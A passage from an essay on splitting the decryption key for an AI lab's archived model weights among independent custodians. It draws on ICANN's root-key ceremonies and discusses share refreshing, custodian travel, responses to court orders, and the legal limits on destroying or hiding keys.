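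The *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) of IANA, the ICANN unit that manages the root zone, requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate a hardware security module that contains the key. A separate group of seven holds shares for recovering the key from a backup, and five of the seven are needed to do so. Nobody in either role may be affiliated with ICANN, its operating subsidiary or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Each of the two sites has its own seven officers, which brings the number of active holders to 21. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists them under 17 countries, including Chile, China, Sweden, Tanzania and Zimbabwe, with only three listed as American.

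All the working equipment is nevertheless in the United States. Officers used the key at ceremonies in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California, in April and August 2026, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) and *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026). ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) requires the operator to be a Californian nonprofit and to keep its main systems in the United States. *IANA Naming Function Review 2* (Heineman and Koch, 2025) recommended four changes to the contract and the review process, none of which would move the equipment.

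The officers' smart cards are also kept inside the secure site. Each card stays in a deposit box, and the officer takes home only the metal key to the box, according to a presentation hosted by RIPE (2020), the European internet operators' forum. The policy sets the same PIN for every card and publishes it. An American court could therefore order ICANN's staff to drill open three boxes without compelling anyone in Tanzania or Chile.

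ICANN planned for something like this when the pandemic stopped officers from travelling in 2020. It proposed a ceremony run only by staff, who would use box keys sent in by the officers or drill the boxes if necessary. On a technical mailing list, Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the cards without their holders would "shatter confidence" in the model. Damas, then one of the officers, described the prospect of staff and a locksmith forcing the boxes while everyone else watched. The officers eventually handed over what was needed voluntarily. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that different staff members in Los Angeles looked after the items, and that seven people would hold the ceremony in front of an online audience. They planned to produce nine months of signatures instead of the usual three.

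ICANN's design aims to assure the public that nobody is misusing the key. It was never meant to put the key beyond the reach of American courts, so this isn't a defect. A laboratory that wanted such protection would have to let custodians keep their own cards, as ICANN's recovery share holders do, and avoid leaving another, easier way to obtain the key on its own premises.

### Custodians who leave, travel or move

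An archive meant to outlast its owner will also outlast most of its custodians. ICANN has replaced 17 of its 21 original holders in 16 years, or about one a year. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* requires departing crypto officers to stay on until a successor can take over, and IANA keeps a pool of vetted backups. According to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, each recovery share holder must prove once a year that the share still exists, typically by sending a photograph of it with a secret phrase.

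A laboratory should collect the card of any employee who leaves, not least because American courts disagree about whether former employees can refuse to produce company records. It can't be sure that nobody copied the share first. The custodians can deal with this by refreshing the shares. In the scheme described earlier, the shares are points on a curve *f* whose value at zero is the key. The custodians jointly generate a second random curve,

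g(x) = cx + dx²

which is zero at *x* = 0, without any of them learning *c* or *d*. The first custodian adds g(1) to the old share, the second adds g(2), and so on. The new shares still give the same key, but they lie on a different curve from the old ones, so a mixture of old and new shares is useless. Shoup (2025) describes a simple scheme that can also pass a key to a new group of holders, suited to groups of up to about 13.

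Refreshing the shares limits how many matching ones an authority can collect over time. Suppose the 0.3 probability of compelling each custodian builds up at about 1 per cent a year over 35 years. If the five custodians refreshed their shares every five years, the probability of an authority ever obtaining three matching shares would fall below 0.01. This estimate assumes that orders arrive at random, so it doesn't apply to an investigator who serves all five custodians in the same month. The custodians must also destroy their old shares, because any three of those can still reconstruct the key.

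Travel can put custodians within reach of a foreign authority. In 2017 a London court convicted the campaigner Muhammad Rabbani of refusing to give his passwords to officers at Heathrow, who had stopped him under a counter-terrorism power that requires no suspicion. A custodian should leave the recovery card behind when travelling, ideally in a bank deposit box. IANA doesn't expect recovery cards to face general import or export restrictions, since each holds only a fragment of a key, but a share that helps to open export-controlled weights might be treated differently. A custodian who plans to emigrate should tell the shares' administrator beforehand, in case the move would put three custodians in one country.

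A country's law may change. Australia's maximum penalty for refusing to help investigators open a computer was six months in 2001. It later rose to two years, and in 2018 to five, or ten in serious cases. Somebody must therefore be able to move shares out of a country that has become unsuitable. If the laboratory can move them, a court may decide that it controls them. It would be safer to let the remaining custodians choose a successor, or to give the task to an independent body.

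### What to tell a custodian who is served

Few custodians will have received a court order before. The laboratory should give them written instructions when they accept a share, for example:

1. Keep the share exactly as it is. Do not destroy it, move it or take part in a refresh until a lawyer has advised you.
2. Call the independent lawyer whose fees the laboratory has agreed to pay. Even a secret British notice allows this.
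3. Check who issued the order, under which law, what it demands and by when.
4. Tell the laboratory and the other custodians, unless the order or the law forbids it.
5. If there are grounds, ask the court to narrow or suspend the order. You could suggest that the laboratory restore the model for supervised testing.
6. If the challenge fails, comply, and keep a record of what you handed over.

The instructions shouldn't tell custodians to refuse every order. Prosecutors could present that as an agreement to obstruct justice, and a volunteer shouldn't have to go to prison for a company's archive. Prearranged signals are also risky. Some companies publish a regular statement that they have received no secret orders, and stop publishing it if one arrives. Where it is a crime to disclose such an order, a court might treat stopping the statement as disclosure.

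### Arrangements made before and after an order

A laboratory is generally free to decide how to store its own property before anyone has a legal claim to see it. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of document destruction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005). Arthur Andersen's staff had shredded papers about the accounting firm's client Enron as regulators began to investigate. The Court reversed the firm's conviction because the jury instructions hadn't required proof that the firm knew it was doing wrong. It noted that businesses commonly have document retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government, and that following a valid policy is not wrongful in ordinary circumstances.

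Destroying or hiding a key can become a crime once a laboratory receives an order or expects an investigation. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a broader offence, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, of destroying or concealing records or objects to obstruct a federal matter, including one the person merely anticipates. Wiping a hardware module that held the only key would probably qualify, and so might sending a card abroad to hide it. In England, perverting the course of justice carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. France punishes destroying evidence to obstruct the discovery of the truth with up to three years in prison and a €45,000 fine.

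In American civil cases, the duty to preserve evidence starts when a party should reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a party destroys irreplaceable electronic evidence to keep it from its opponent, the judge can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable, or even enter judgment against that party. Destroying the key could have the same consequences as deleting the weights.

The same laboratory could therefore be free to disperse the key to one model but not another. OpenAI already faces lawsuits about GPT-4o. If it now gave away its ability to decrypt a relevant version, a judge could reasonably suspect it of trying to keep the model from the plaintiffs. OpenAI could first ask the court for permission, or keep a separate copy that it could still decrypt. Routine maintenance also needs care during a dispute. Replacing a custodian who has died preserves access, but destroying old shares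 after being ordered to produce them could be a crime.

### Whether dispersal obstructs legitimate investigations

Even a lawful arrangement may be objectionable. Suppose a laboratory conceals evidence that a model helped users commit serious crimes, then retires the model and sends the key shares to five countries. Investigators might need years of treaty requests to collect the three they need. By then, witnesses may have forgotten what they saw and the deadline for bringing charges may have passed. Families suing over a death would have even less chance of obtaining the shares, because they can't use treaties reserved for governments. Ordinary businesses aren't expected to make their records this hard to obtain, and it isn't obvious why AI companies should be allowed to.

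Defenders of dispersal can reply that weights are unlike most business records, because nobody can undo the theft of a dangerous model. Dispersal slows down a prosecutor, but it also stops an intruder, a corrupt employee or a government acting without legal authority. Supervised testing is enough for most investigations, so the custodians could approve restoring the model temporarily on secure machines.

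This reply works only if the custodians have agreed to do that. The trust deed could require them to cooperate when a named court, after hearing from the laboratory, orders a supervised test. The laboratory could also deposit a hash of the weights with that court for comparison. Without such a procedure, the design blocks a judge with a valid order just as it blocks a thief, and legislators would have good reason to prohibit it. But a laboratory that adopts the procedure accepts that a court in at least one country can have the archive opened, so it has to choose a country whose courts it expects to trust for decades.
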